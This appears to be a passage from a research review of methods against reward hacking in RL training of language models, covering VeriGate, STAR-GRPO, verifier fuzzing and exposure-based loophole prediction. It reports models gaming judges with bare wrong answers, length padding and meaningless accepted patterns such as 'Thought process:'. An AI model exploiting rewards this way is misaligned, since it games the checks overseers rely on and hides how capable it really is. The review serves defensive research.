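The gate made the largest difference: restricting the multiplied reward to failed groups alone raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's gains over GRPO are modest, at 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. The paper's figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, and a jump from 15.10% to 27.71% on AMC dominates the first. Dr. GRPO, which needs no process reward model, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate. The process reward alone did little harm to the larger model, but that model's runs updated only a small set of added weights, so its size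 may not be the reason.

To measure hacking, the researchers scored responses to hard problems with the process reward model used in training and with Math-Shepherd, which they had not used in training. The model trained only on the process reward averaged 0.51 on the training reward model and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The smaller gap is good evidence that VeriGate exploited the training reward model less, but weaker evidence that it reasoned better, because Math-Shepherd can also be wrong and both trained models got fewer than 2% of these problems right.

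Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if all the summed scores for a prompt shift or stretch by the same amount. This doesn't rule out hacking by adding steps. A writing style that raises each step's score equally would still help longer responses, because the totals for their early steps include more scores. For example, if two failed responses have four and two steps, all scored at 0.5, the first step of the longer response gets an advantage of +1.72, while the first step of the shorter one gets −0.16.

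In another of their experiments, adding the answer reward to every step score brought no consistent improvement at any weight they tried. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues explain how simply adding rewards can fail. If a correct answer and a short response each earn one point, a model can earn the point for brevity without solving the problem. When asked for a remainder that takes several steps to compute, one trained model wrote only "Answer: 1", which was wrong.

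Their remedy gives credit for the extra quality only when the answer is correct. With a bonus for short responses, Qwen3-4B reached 58.1% on pass@4 under this rule, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were summed. The same rule could apply to a reasoning score, though their experiment tested only brevity. Wrong answers would then earn nothing, even with well-presented reasoning, and correct answers would earn more if their reasoning was sound.

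### Reducing the weight of doubtful scores

Tian and colleagues introduced STAR-GRPO in September 2026. It estimates how reliable each score is before computing the group's baseline, to keep a false reward from distorting the rest of its group.

The method scores every rollout with both the training scorer and a second scorer, called the anchor. In the medical experiment, both scores run from 0 to 1. A rollout keeps its full weight unless its training score exceeds its anchor score by more than about 0.16. If the excess is 0.3, the weight drops to about 0.07. The weights affect both the group's baseline and the size of each rollout's advantage. Another factor shrinks the whole update if most of the group's scores are doubtful.

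Suppose seven of eight rollouts score 0 and the eighth, a suspicious one with a weight of 0.1, scores 1. Ordinary GRPO gives the suspicious rollout an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. Multiplying the suspicious advantage by 0.1 reduces it to +0.26 but leaves the others at −0.38. Using a weighted mean and standard deviation still gives the suspicious rollout +0.84, because the standard deviation also shrinks. STAR-GRPO uses a formula that limits the influence of extreme scores, which keeps the suspicious advantage at or below 0.1 and the others within about 0.014 of zero.

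Tian and colleagues first tested the method on a software bug. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and its reward model use different numbers for the same pieces of text, so passing the numbers across untranslated makes the reward model score the wrong text. Ordinary GRPO exploited this, and the untranslated score rose from −1.9 to 9.6 as responses grew to the maximum length. STAR-GRPO trained on the translated score and used the untranslated one only to estimate reliability. The translated score rose by 1.8 points. But plain GRPO trained on the translated score gained 3.2 points, with much shorter responses. The two runs averaged their losses differently and neither was repeated, so this doesn't prove that STAR-GRPO slowed learning, but it does suggest that fixing the translation was enough without STAR-GRPO.

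The medical experiment is more relevant, because no one could simply repair the reward. Qwen3-4B trained on rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the anchor and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent evaluator:

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

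The independent quality score rose while the training score fell slightly, which we would expect if the model was exploiting its judge less. However, the gap between the judges remained large, and each method had only one run. STAR-GRPO also used information from a second judge, which ordinary GRPO did not have. A run that averaged the two judges' scores would help show whether the improvement came from the new formula or just from the extra judge.

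The extra judge roughly doubles the number of scoring calls. It also can't expose a mistake that both judges make. Tian and colleagues prove that if an error raises both scores equally, the difference between the scores contains no evidence of it.

### Looking for loopholes before training

Fixing the verifier is a simpler remedy for some of the errors it accepts. Software engineers use fuzzing, the automatic generation of awkward inputs, to find bugs. In June 2026, Ray's *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applied fuzzing to verifiers. The method generates responses with known faults, runs them through the verifier and a stricter reference version, and records every response that the verifier accepts but the reference version rejects.

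Ray deliberately wrote faulty verifiers for arithmetic, structured commands and short programs. The arithmetic verifier accepted any response whose first number was right, and it passed 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero. For code, no longer counting printed text as a correct result cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

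Because Ray planted these bugs, the rates don't show how common such errors are. A test of Math-Verify, a widely used answer checker, is more informative. It accepted 10 of 60 responses Ray had labelled wrong. All ten mentioned the correct value in prose without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the required format. A stricter checker accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the 60, but it could read fewer formats.

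The tests run on an ordinary computer without a GPU and use few resources compared with a failed training run. A simple search found a rewarded wrong answer within four attempts in every trial with the faulty arithmetic verifier. But the search chose from a fixed list of templates, and Ray did not train a language model. Fuzzing finds only the kinds of error its author thinks to generate.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use exposure to predict which loopholes a model will exploit. Exposure is how often the model produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In a training step with 256 responses, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about three times. A pattern that appears in 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about once, so the first should spread sooner despite its lower acceptance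 rate.

They tested this with 14 meaningless patterns, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", which some judges accept as correct answers. In all 12 main GRPO runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, though that pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% versus 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate judge in only one.

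All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted pattern is often the only success in its group and so gets a large advantage. This supports testing a judge on problems the model usually fails. The prediction covers only the first pattern to spread, and in several runs another pattern with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it. The researchers also had to fine-tune their 1.5-billion-parameter model to teach it the patterns. Without fine-tuning, it almost never produced them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

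Researchers may have to fix loopholes repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi describe retraining a judge to reject known trigger words. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found other words that the retrained judges accepted in 9% to 31% of cases.

### Which failure each method addresses

The methods differ most in what they do with flawed positives, accepted errors and groups in which every rollout fails:

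| Method | Flawed positive | Accepted error | Every rollout rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric reward | Lower score if the marker finds the flaw | Lower score if the marker finds the error | Partial credit can separate the rollouts |
| VeriGate | No change | No change | Step scores supply a signal |
| STAR-GRPO | Less weight if the anchor assesses reasoning and disagrees | Less weight if the two scorers disagree | No added signal |
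| Fuzzing and exposure tests | No change | Can reveal the error before training | No change |

Rubric rewards cover the most cases but depend most on a model judge. FAPO's penalty for flawed positives is narrower, since it keeps the answer check and uses a judge only on correct answers. Isomorphic verification, audits and occasional use of a perfect verifier target errors that the usual verifier accepts. They don't improve bad reasoning that leads to the right answer unless they also check the reasoning.

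If seven rollouts fail and the verifier wrongly accepts the eighth, VeriGate treats the group as informative and leaves the step scores unused. The wrongly accepted rollout then gets the full advantage of +2.65. Fuzzing could remove the loophole. All eight rollouts would then fail, and VeriGate could supply a signal from the step scores. No one has yet tested fuzzing and VeriGate together. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.
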